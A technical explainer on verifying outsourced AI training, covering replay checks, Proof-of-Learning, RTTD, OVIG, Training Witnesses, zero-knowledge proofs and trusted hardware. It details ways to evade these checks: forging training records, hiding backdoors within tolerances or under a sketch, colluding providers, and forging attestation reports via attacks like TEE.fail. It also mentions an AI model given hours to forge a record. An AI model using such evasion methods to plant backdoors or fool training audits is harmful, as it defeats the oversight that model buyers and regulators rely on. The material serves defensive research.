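PyTorch has a setting that restricts it to deterministic operations, which give the same result every time on the same hardware and software. In 2021, this was a poor solution. When Jia and colleagues used the setting for the whole ResNet-20 run, the drift fell from 95.5% to 56.9%, but training took much more computation and accuracy dropped by more than a percentage point. For the larger ResNet-50, the drift didn't fall.

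Determinism on a single type of machine has since become more practical, and Zheng and colleagues found no meaningful slowdown in their tests. In a short test with a 100-million-parameter model, *Training Witnesses* reports bit-for-bit identical losses with and without its monitoring software.

Getting identical results on different types of GPU is harder. Optimistic verifiable training, which Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024, achieves this by recording how the trainer's machine rounds. Suppose both machines round to whole numbers. The trainer's machine computes 2.5000001 and rounds up to 3, while the auditor's computes 2.4999999 and would round down to 2. The trainer's log records that the value was rounded up, so the auditor's machine also rounds up and both get 3. The auditor should follow the log only when her own value is very close to the halfway point, because otherwise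 the trainer could use the log to manipulate the result.

The rounding log can be very large, because it has to cover the whole forward and backward computation even if the team trains only a few of the parameters. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with its own, which allows a tolerance, on the same fine-tuning job. By its accounting, the rounding log required 4.75 times as much additional computation and about 1,149 times as much storage as the tolerance-based method.

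The 2025 system *Verde* instead uses a library that fixes the order of operations on every type of hardware. Exact results also make it easy to settle disputes between two providers who ran the same job. If their final hashes differ, a referee compares their hashes at the halfway point to find which half contains the first disagreement, then repeats the process within that half. With 1,000 segments, ten comparisons are enough to find one that the two providers started from the same state but ended in different states. The referee reruns only that segment. This catches even a single false segment if one of the providers is honest, but the customer has to pay for the whole run at least twice.

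### Allowing a tolerance

A tolerance has to be larger than the drift of honest replays and much smaller than the effect of any change worth detecting. The team can estimate the drift by replaying a short honest run on several types of hardware. If it sets the tolerance too low, more honest segments will fail, and the chance of rejecting an honest run grows with the number of segments audited. With a false rejection rate of 1% per segment, an audit of 29 segments would reject an honest run about 25% of the time.

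If the tolerance is too high, deliberate errors in the same direction can add up, as with the forward-pass checks. If the tolerance allows a weight to be off by 0.001 per segment, honest errors would typically reach about 0.03 over 1,000 segments, but an attacker could move the weight by 1, unless the training pulls it back.

Longer segments need less storage but a higher tolerance. For the model with 7 billion parameters, each full checkpoint takes 84 gigabytes, so a record with 1,000 segments takes about 84 terabytes. Making the segments ten times as long reduces this to 8.4 terabytes, but the drift can then grow over ten times as many steps.

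### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

Proof-of-Learning aims to settle disputes over stolen models as well as to check outsourced training. A thief may have the weights but not the record of how the owner produced them. This record contains regular checkpoints, the batches with their hashes, and the settings. The owner encrypts it for the verifier, then signs and publishes it, so a thief can't copy it and claim to have been first.

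The verifier first checks the initial weights, because a thief could otherwise present the stolen weights as a lucky random start and train the model for a few more steps. A statistical test compares the weights in each layer with the distribution that the initialisation method should produce. In the experiments, ResNet-20 failed this test after about 7 training steps and ResNet-50 after one, when both were still barely better than guessing. A model that starts from pretrained weights needs a separate proof for those weights.

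The verifier then replays the segments in each epoch that changed the weights most, instead of a random sample. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training rarely makes large jumps, while someone forging a record would probably need some.

They also suggested that one checkpoint per epoch was often enough, but each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier who replays the largest segment in every epoch repeats the whole run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, she can replay a tenth of the run, but the record takes ten times the storage. Over 200 epochs, she would also see nearly every training example, which is a problem if the data is confidential.

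*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described ways to forge a training record with much less work than training takes. The argument for the scheme's security was that working backwards from the stolen weights takes at least as much computation as training. That doesn't rule out forgery, because a forged record only has to pass the checks and doesn't have to trace a genuine path backwards.

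Checking the largest updates is one weakness, because the forger can predict where the verifier will look. He can train honestly on one segment per epoch with a high learning rate and keep the changes in the invented segments smaller. If the verifier instead picks segments at random after the commitment, the forger loses this advantage.

A forger can also exploit the tolerance. Suppose the distance between a random start and the stolen weights is 100, and the verifier accepts a difference of 0.5 per segment. The forger draws a straight line between the two, places a checkpoint every 0.5 and declares a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up 0.5 from the next checkpoint and the segment passes. A specification that fixes the learning rate before training would stop this version of the attack.

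A forger can invent training examples whose gradients lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. Proof-of-Learning requires hashes of the data, which stop him from making up examples after he publishes the training record, but not before. A team can close this gap by committing to its dataset before training.

Even then, many wrong checkpoints can pass the comparison. As *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* points out, the distance between two checkpoints reduces millions of weights to one number, so very different checkpoints can be equally far from the correct one.

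Proof-of-Learning requires trust in the verifier but not in the trainer's hardware. It can expose a thief who has no plausible record, or a provider whose weights are far from the replayed ones. It misses changes in segments the verifier doesn't replay, and any change smaller than the tolerance.

### Running the same segment with several providers

A customer who outsources training may not have the hardware to re-run any of it. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this situation called Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD). One provider, the primary server, trains the whole model. For randomly chosen segments of the training, the customer also sends the starting weights and the same task to other providers.

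The providers use different random seeds, so even honest results differ. RTTD therefore compares how the models behave instead of their weights. It hides parts of some reference inputs, records how each model's predictions change, and turns these changes into a signature for the model. Honest models should have similar signatures. RTTD looks for the tightest group of distances between models and tests whether the primary server's distances belong to it.

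The main experiment had 15 settings with 16 servers each. Half the servers were honest, and the other half each used a different backdoor. RTTD identified all 120 malicious servers and wrongly accused one of the 120 honest ones. It didn't blame honest servers when another server had planted a backdoor before the segment began.

Re-running much of the training this way is expensive. One of the training runs in the paper had 45 segments of 2,000 steps. Repeating one segment on 15 more servers would add a third to the training cost, and that segment would have a 2.2% chance of containing an attack confined to one step. An auditor with her own hardware could repeat the same segment for 2.2% of the training cost. The customer can use fewer servers, but Jia and colleagues needed about six honest ones for the statistical test to be at least 95% accurate.

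RTTD assumes that malicious providers don't work together. If a majority of them return the same backdoored model, that model looks normal and the honest ones look suspicious. The customer also has to choose the learning rate carefully. When it was ten times higher, honest models differed so much that RTTD couldn't identify their group reliably.

The paper tested RTTD against attackers who knew how it worked, including some who knew the exact reference inputs. The attackers trained a clean copy of the model and made the backdoored one imitate it on partly hidden inputs, but the imitation was never close enough to pass. Lowering the learning rate on the backdoored data got past a comparison of the models' weights, but not a comparison of their behaviour.

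All these tests used classifiers, and the signature doesn't work for models that generate text. Su and colleagues built a version of it for the language model Qwen3-4B, with one attacked server and six honest ones. Their attack passed the check and still changed 64 of 100 chosen predictions. This tested only the comparison method, not the full RTTD system, but it suggests the method doesn't transfer easily to language models.

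### Comparing gradients

OVIG, published in 2026, is a method for outsourced fine-tuning. The customer publishes the task, and the provider trains the model and records commitments to its checkpoints on a blockchain. A random number drawn afterwards selects which segments of the training to audit. Every member of a committee repeats those segments, and the majority decides the result. The protocol also checks that each segment starts where the previous one ended, that the last one ends at the delivered model, and that parameters the provider was not supposed to train haven't changed.

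At the end of each segment, a committee member has both the replayed weights and the recorded weights. She computes the gradient on the same batch at each and compares the two gradients to see how much the difference in weights matters to the loss. The losses in the data-order example were ½(w − 1)² and 2(w + 1)². If the two versions of w differ by 0.01, the gradients differ by 0.01 for the first loss and by 0.04 for the second, which curves more steeply.

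OVIG also checks the differences between gradient values at 23 percentiles, from the 1st percentile to the maximum, because a single overall distance can hide how the differences are distributed. For example, the Euclidean distance is 1 if 100 values all differ by 0.1, but it is also 1 if one value differs by 1 and the other 99 match. The percentiles distinguish these cases. OVIG checks both absolute and relative differences this way.

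Su and colleagues set the limits by replaying honest training on ten types of GPU and taking the largest differences they saw. For each model, 100 steps were enough to give stable limits. Over the next 3,000 honest steps, at most 0.433% exceeded them. For actual audits, they multiply the limits by 3.

These wider limits also worked when the type of GPU, the input length or the choice of trained layers changed, rejecting at most 0.1% of honest segments. But limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a set of general instructions. At that rate, an audit of 25 segments would wrongly reject an honest provider about 24% of the time, so the customer should recalibrate for each dataset.

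OVIG detected every segment in which the provider had dropped a tenth of the batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used lower precision or altered the data. When each segment was one step long, the differences were typically hundreds to millions of times the limits.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the check's limits. He chose 100 inputs for which the model only slightly preferred the correct answer, and added a small amount of a second gradient that favoured the second-choice answer, as much as the check allowed. With no check, he changed 86% of the chosen answers on Qwen3-4B and 100% on two classifiers. OVIG reduced this to zero on all three models.

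The table shows how often the same attack succeeded against a check that measures only the distance between weights, as Proof-of-Learning does.

| Steps per segment | Qwen3-4B | BERT (text classifier) | ResNet (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

The attack never succeeded against OVIG at any of these lengths. This is strong evidence that comparing gradients works better than comparing weights, but the attacker varied only the strength of his addition. An attacker who also shaped it to fit under the 23 percentile limits might do better. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the attack. In a separate experiment without any check, the attacker changed all ten chosen answers on ResNet, and its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

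Su and colleagues report that OVIG adds 14.3% to the computation when five committee members each repeat 5% of a run of a million steps, in segments of 2,000. This is probably too low, because five members who each repeat 5% of the steps redo 25% of the run between them. The paper's overhead figures include 4.58 hours of committee work, but the paper lists the cost of the same work as $6.20, which pays for about 8.9 hours at the hourly rate implied by its other results. With 8.9 hours, the overhead would be about 27%. Neither overhead figure includes the calibration.

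The audit in this example covers 25 of 500 segments, so it has a 5% chance of including a single false one. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, $493 in this example, which the provider loses if the committee rejects any segment. This may deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but a backdoor can be worth much more. If it were worth $1 million to the provider, the paper's formula would require the payment and the penalty to total about $21 million.

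OVIG also doesn't cover tampering with the optimiser state, such as planting false averages for Adam, or deviations that barely affect the gradient. It assumes that most committee members are honest and that the provider cares about money. The members see the training data they replay, so the method doesn't suit confidential data without further protection.

### Recording every step and replaying during the run

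*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, checks the training while it is still running. A program on the trainer's machine records every update and occasionally repeats one immediately, while the necessary data is still available. The replay uses the same hardware and compiled code as the training, which avoids drift between different machines.

Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so the program first reduces them to a sketch, a much smaller set of numbers. Suppose a row has two weights, 3 and 5, and the program multiplies them by the fixed vector (0.6, 0.8). The sketch is 1.8 + 4 = 5.8. Changing only one weight always changes the sketch. An attacker who wants to keep it at 5.8 has to change both weights in the right proportion, for example by adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 0.6 from the second. If the program uses 20 random vectors for each row, the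 attacker has to change at least 21 weights in a row to keep its sketch the same.

The sketches help to show that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and that the final model belongs to the record, but they don't show that each update was correct. To check this, the program commits to the weights before and after an update, then draws a random number to decide whether to repeat it. If it repeats the update, it compares the sketch, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded versions. In the experiments, it repeated 1% of the updates.

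A single false update therefore goes undetected at least 99% of the time. The paper says that a cheat would need about 100 full training runs to get one past the checks, but this isn't true for a cheat who falsifies only a few updates. He would have to falsify 299 for the program to have a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker still for changes that the sketch can't detect. If an attacker makes such a change to only 21 of 2.02 billion weights, a replay exposes it only if the one weight it compares exactly is among them. The chance of catching each false update is about one in ten billion. But it may be hard to find a change that is useful to the attacker and that the sketch can't detect.

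*Training Witnesses* tested this with an attacker who knew the sketch. The attacker optimised a finished model with 100 million parameters to behave differently on chosen texts while trying to keep the sketch the same. The check detected every altered version, partly because ordinary floating-point numbers make it hard to cancel a change exactly. The experiment did not test how well an attacker could hide false updates during training.

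The system also almost always detected undeclared, missing and replaced training data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. The changes were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to find with random checks. An attacker who put them all into a few batches would be much harder to catch.

The system limits the size of the update program to stop a trainer from hiding extra data in it. The system can't rule out a backdoor in the starting weights, so the verifier has to inspect those separately.

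The largest test trained a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs. Training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much GPU memory. This low overhead depends on trusting the recording program, whose developers scrambled its code to make it hard to analyse or imitate. They also gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a record, and it failed, but they haven't commissioned a full professional security audit. A zero-knowledge proof could verify the training mathematically without requiring this trust, but would take far more computation.

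### How the methods compare

The costs in the table come from different models and cover different shares of the run, so they are not a ranking.

| Method | Whom or what it trusts | What it catches | What escapes it | Adaptive attackers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning | The verifier | Missing or implausible training records | Changes in segments not replayed or within the tolerance | Later attacks forged records | Stored checkpoints and the replayed steps |
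| RTTD | Enough honest providers, and no collusion among the others | Backdoor training in a repeated segment | Other segments; colluding providers; generative models | Failed in the original tests; succeeded against a version for a language model | One extra segment per added provider, for each segment repeated |
| OVIG | A committee majority, honest calibration and a provider who responds to penalties | Deviations that affect the gradient in an audited segment | Other segments; attacks on the optimiser state | One type tested, with no successes | 14.3% more computation reported, probably about 27% |
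| *Training Witnesses* | The recording program on the trainer's machine | Many false updates, and most changes to the final weights | Most attacks confined to a few updates; backdoors in the starting weights | Tested on a finished model, with no successes | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory |

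## Cryptographic proofs and protected hardware

An auditor who replays training steps has to see the weights and data, which a trainer may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof can convince the auditor that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. With protected hardware, the processor shields a running program from everyone else on the machine and signs a statement identifying it.

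### Proving the step from 1 to 1.2

In the one-weight model, suppose the trainer wants to prove that the weight went correctly from 1 to 1.2, without revealing either weight or the training example (input 2, target 3). Both sides know the update rule and the learning rate of 0.1. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the trainer writes everything except the input in tenths. He then claims to know secret numbers that satisfy four equations:

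| Step | Equation | Secret values |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | P = W·x | 20 = 10 × 2 |
| Error | E = P − T | −10 = 20 − 30 |
| Gradient | D = E·x | −20 = −10 × 2 |
| Update | 10·W′ = 10·W − D | 120 = 100 + 20 |

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, prove the same kind of equations for a whole network, with matrices in place of single numbers.

The trainer first commits to each secret number. A SHA-256 hash would fix the numbers, but nobody can calculate with hashes. Many proof systems therefore use Pedersen commitments:

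Com(v) = v·G + r·H

Here G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together, and r is a fresh random number that hides v. To change v later, the trainer would have to work out how G and H are related, and nobody has published an efficient way to do this on ordinary computers.

The verifier can add commitments without opening them. For the update equation, she calculates 10·Com(W) − Com(D) − 10·Com(W′). The multiples of G add up to 100 + 20 − 120 = 0, so only a multiple of H remains, and the trainer gives a short proof that he knows which multiple. If he had committed to a new weight of 0.8, the sum would contain 40·G and he couldn't give that proof. Checking the two multiplications takes extra messages, because these commitments can only be added.

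The next step starts from the same commitment to W′, which links the steps into one run. The trainer must also prove that the example belongs to the committed dataset. The verifier learns that the equations hold, but not the weights or the example. She does learn the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

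### Checking a large matrix product

For matrices, the verifier can extend Freivalds' test by multiplying from both sides. Take the earlier matrices A and B, whose correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). She picks the random vectors (2, 1) for the left and (1, 3) for the right. Multiplying A by the left vector gives (5, 8), and multiplying B by the right vector gives (23, 31). Multiplying C by both vectors gives a single number, 363, which should equal 5 × 23 + 8 × 31.

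With 4,096 columns, this sum would have 4,096 products. The sum-check protocol halves the number in each round:

1. The trainer draws a line through each pair of numbers. 5 + 3t gives 5 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1, and 23 + 8t gives 23 and 31.
2. He multiplies the lines and sends the result, 115 + 109t + 24t².
3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 115 and 248, add up to 363.
4. She picks a random t, say 5. One product is left to check, 20 × 63 = 1,260, and the polynomial also gives 1,260.

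Twelve rounds reduce 4,096 products to one. If the last entry of C were 51, the total would be 366, and the trainer would have to send a different polynomial to match it. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, and real systems pick t from around 2²⁵⁴ values, so he would almost certainly fail the check at t. To keep the numbers secret, he sends commitments to them.

### Why rounding and ReLU are expensive

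Proof systems use exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results, so most systems replace floating-point numbers with scaled whole numbers. Sun and colleagues multiply each number by 65,536 and round, so 1.2 becomes 78,643.

Multiplying two numbers that are each scaled by 65,536 gives a product that is 65,536 times too large, so the trainer has to divide by 65,536 and round. He supplies the quotient and the remainder, and proves that the remainder is between 0 and 65,535. One way is to split the remainder into 16 bits and show that each bit b satisfies b·(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. A single rounding therefore adds 18 equations: 16 for the bits, one to reassemble them and one for the division.

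ReLU needs similar help. The trainer supplies the size m of the input and a bit s that is 1 if the input is positive:

input = m·(2s − 1) and output = m·s

For an input of −0.8, m is 0.8 and s is 0, so the output is 0. The prover also has to prove that m isn't negative. Otherwise, the prover could choose m = −0.8 and s = 1, which fits the same input but gives an output of −0.8.

Language models also use softmax, which turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1 and requires exponentials. The trainer and the verifier agree on a public table of inputs and results, and the trainer proves that every pair used in the computation is in the table. *zkLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), splits each input into five pieces because one table of 65,536 entries can't cover the range. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time.

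Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, describe what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which both the prover and the verifier calculate approximately. The verifier always accepts an honest result within a small distance of the exact one, and almost always rejects a result beyond a larger distance. The work is still theoretical and covers additions and multiplications. The precision its bound requires grows with the number of consecutive operations, so bfloat16 would probably not be precise enough for a deep network.

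### What the systems achieve

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. Generating the proof took under 10 minutes, after about an hour of data-dependent preparation.

Sun and colleagues moved to a network with eight hidden layers. Proving one training step on its own took 49 seconds when they proved the layers in order. Stacking 1,024 steps and proving them together cut this to 0.86 seconds per step.

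*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that builds proofs recursively. Each new proof covers the latest training step and also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run, and its size does not depend on how long training lasts. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time.

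Most of the work on language models covers LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, beside them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Liao and colleagues produced proofs for single LoRA steps, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also combined the steps into one proof for the run.

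| System | Model and batch | Proving time per step | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10 million parameters, 64 examples | 0.86 s | 33 bytes per step, plus 8.7 kB of commitments | 0.19 s per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million parameters, 16 examples | 15 min | 1.63 MB for the run | 0.13 s for the run |
| Liao and colleagues | Adapters on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, 1 example | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s per step |
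| Akgül and colleagues | Adapters of rank 8 and 16, 64 examples | 17–31 s | 4–6 MB for the run | Under 0.2 s for the run |

The last row needs independent confirmation, because Akgül and colleagues report a far shorter time for a batch of 64 than Liao and colleagues needed for one example. Their fixed-point arithmetic also made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

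Some newer methods certify a property of the training or its result instead of every operation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes these as audits. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) proves that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. In the one-weight model, the distance from the optimum is the size of the gradient divided by 4. At w = 1.49 the gradient is −0.04, so the weight must be 0.01 from the optimum, however the trainer got there. The proof also stops the trainer from biasing the model through the choice of seed. But the method requires a loss with a single lowest point, which rules out deep networks.

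Liang and colleagues prove the loss of a finished language model on texts that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed to the weights. They estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, and that verification takes under half a second. For the smaller models, the proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes, and committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model. These times are sums of separate benchmarks on a 512-token text, not measurements of one complete proof.

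Their proof does not show how the trainer produced the weights, and a backdoor would barely change the loss on texts without the trigger. The proof is also for a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Some backdoors work only in a quantised or compiled model, so a good result for that copy may not apply to the version in use.

### The gap to a large training run

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each example, so one training step of Sun and colleagues' network takes about 3.8 billion operations. Proving that step takes one GPU 0.86 seconds, a rate of 4.5 billion operations a second. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 16,384 GPUs. At the same proving rate per GPU, that many GPUs would need about 16,000 years to prove the run.

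Fine-tuning is closer to practical. For the slowest model that Liao and colleagues tested, a step takes about 803 seconds, including commitments. At that rate, 1,000 steps with one example each would take just over nine days. With 64 examples per step, they could take more than a year and a half if the time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design with less overhead in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The trainer hashes intermediate results during the run, while a device on the network independently records the traffic between machines. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer repeats it on GPUs and proves that randomly chosen entries match the record under the GPU's real rounding rules. The three researchers estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% on training, excluding the proofs.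 An earlier estimate put the overhead of a full proof at about 500,000 times.

Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Because it checks only a sample of steps, it could miss an attack confined to a few of them, as replay can.

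### How protected hardware works

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and blocks the host operating system and the cloud provider's staff from reading it. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs can join such an environment over an encrypted connection to the processor.

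Before the customer sends any data, she checks the machine through remote attestation:

1. The processor hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a key that should never leave the chip. The GPU produces a similar report.
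4. The customer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
5. If everything matches, she sends the key that decrypts the training data.

If somebody had flipped the sign in the update rule, the measurement would differ and the key holder would not release the key. But the hardware usually measures only what loads at the start. A Python program loads much of its code later, so the measured software has to check the hash of every file loaded after that. An insider who controls the host can still switch it off, because these environments don't protect availability.

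Overhead depends heavily on how much the team protects. Akgül and colleagues measured an overhead of 3% to 6% when they put the batch selection and some control software in a protected environment but left the activations and gradients outside. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that whole training steps on four protected GPUs took 8 times as long on average as without protection, and up to 41.6 times as long, mainly because the GPUs had to encrypt and authenticate every gradient they exchanged. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic in hardware and run almost as fast as without protection.

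### Which guarantees have failed

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way, and the repetitions revealed secret keys, including the keys that Intel machines use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers used this to run AI jobs that only appeared to have Nvidia's protection.

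A few weeks earlier, another group had published Battering RAM, an attack that breaks memory integrity by using a $50 device to make a processor read old encrypted data as if it were current. During training, such an attack might restore old weights without the program detecting the change.

Intel and AMD replied that these products do not protect against physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia said physical access controls can reduce the risk.

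Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the German security institute CISPA published StackWarp, which let a malicious host change how a program ran inside an AMD-protected virtual machine. AMD released updates to fix the flaw.

Protected hardware is still useful against other cloud customers and remote intruders, as long as someone installs the updates. Its attestation reports are much weaker evidence when the data centre's owner is not trusted, because the owner can attach a device to the memory and forge a report.

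### What a valid result establishes

A proof concerns the arithmetic, and an attestation concerns the identity of the software. The table shows how each responds to the same problems.

| Problem | Proof of every update | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty chip flips a sign | Detected | Missed |
| A malicious package in the approved software doubles the gradient | Detected | Missed |
| Somebody replaces the approved software | Detected if it changes an update | Detected |
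| An attacker has stolen the attestation key | Doesn't matter | Missed |
| The declared loss contains a backdoor term | Missed | Missed |
| The committed dataset contains poisoned examples | Missed | Missed |

The proof detects the malicious package because the doubled gradient no longer satisfies the equations, provided the team writes the equations from the run specification without using the package. The attestation misses the package because the measurement includes it and matches the approved value.

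Neither cryptographic proofs nor protected hardware helps if the specification is malicious. Suppose the declared loss gives a weight of 0.7 to the real task and 0.3 to a backdoor. The trainer can prove that he computed every update correctly, and the hardware's measurement of the program will match the approved one. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the data, so the verifier can't check it for poison. Somebody she trusts has to review the program and the data before the trainer commits to them.

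The verifier should also require a public random seed and a record of every run, so that the trainer can't prove only the run he likes best. She must also check that the delivered weights match the final commitment, since a proof is valid only for the model it was made for.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on who has to keep secrets from whom. If the auditor may see the data and weights, replay usually makes the best use of compute. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reported that its replay method was about 220 times as efficient per step as Kaizen. If the trainer accepts a recording program on its own machines, *Training Witnesses* also has low overhead.

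A hospital that wants a cloud provider to train a model on patient records may need to keep the provider from reading them. A zero-knowledge proof hides the records from the verifier, but the provider producing the proof can still read them. Protected hardware can hide them from the provider too. The hospital then has to trust the chip manufacturers and whoever guards the machines, so it should ask where the servers are and who can open them.

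When a company has to convince a regulator without revealing its weights, the two could run the replay inside protected hardware and release only the result. The company shouldn't have sole control of that hardware, because it would gain most from a forged report. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider cryptographic proofs more suitable for agreements between countries, which may not trust each other's chip manufacturers. Such proofs are currently practical only for small networks, short fine-tuning runs and tests of a finished model.

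A trainer with a limited budget can also prove a random sample of steps. He would train in fixed-point arithmetic to make every step exactly repeatable, and commit to the adapters after each step, before anyone draws the sample. For the model that needs 803 seconds per step, proving 29 of 1,000 steps would take about six and a half hours instead of nine days. As with replay, the sample would probably expose a trainer who falsified a tenth of the steps, but probably not one who falsified a single step.
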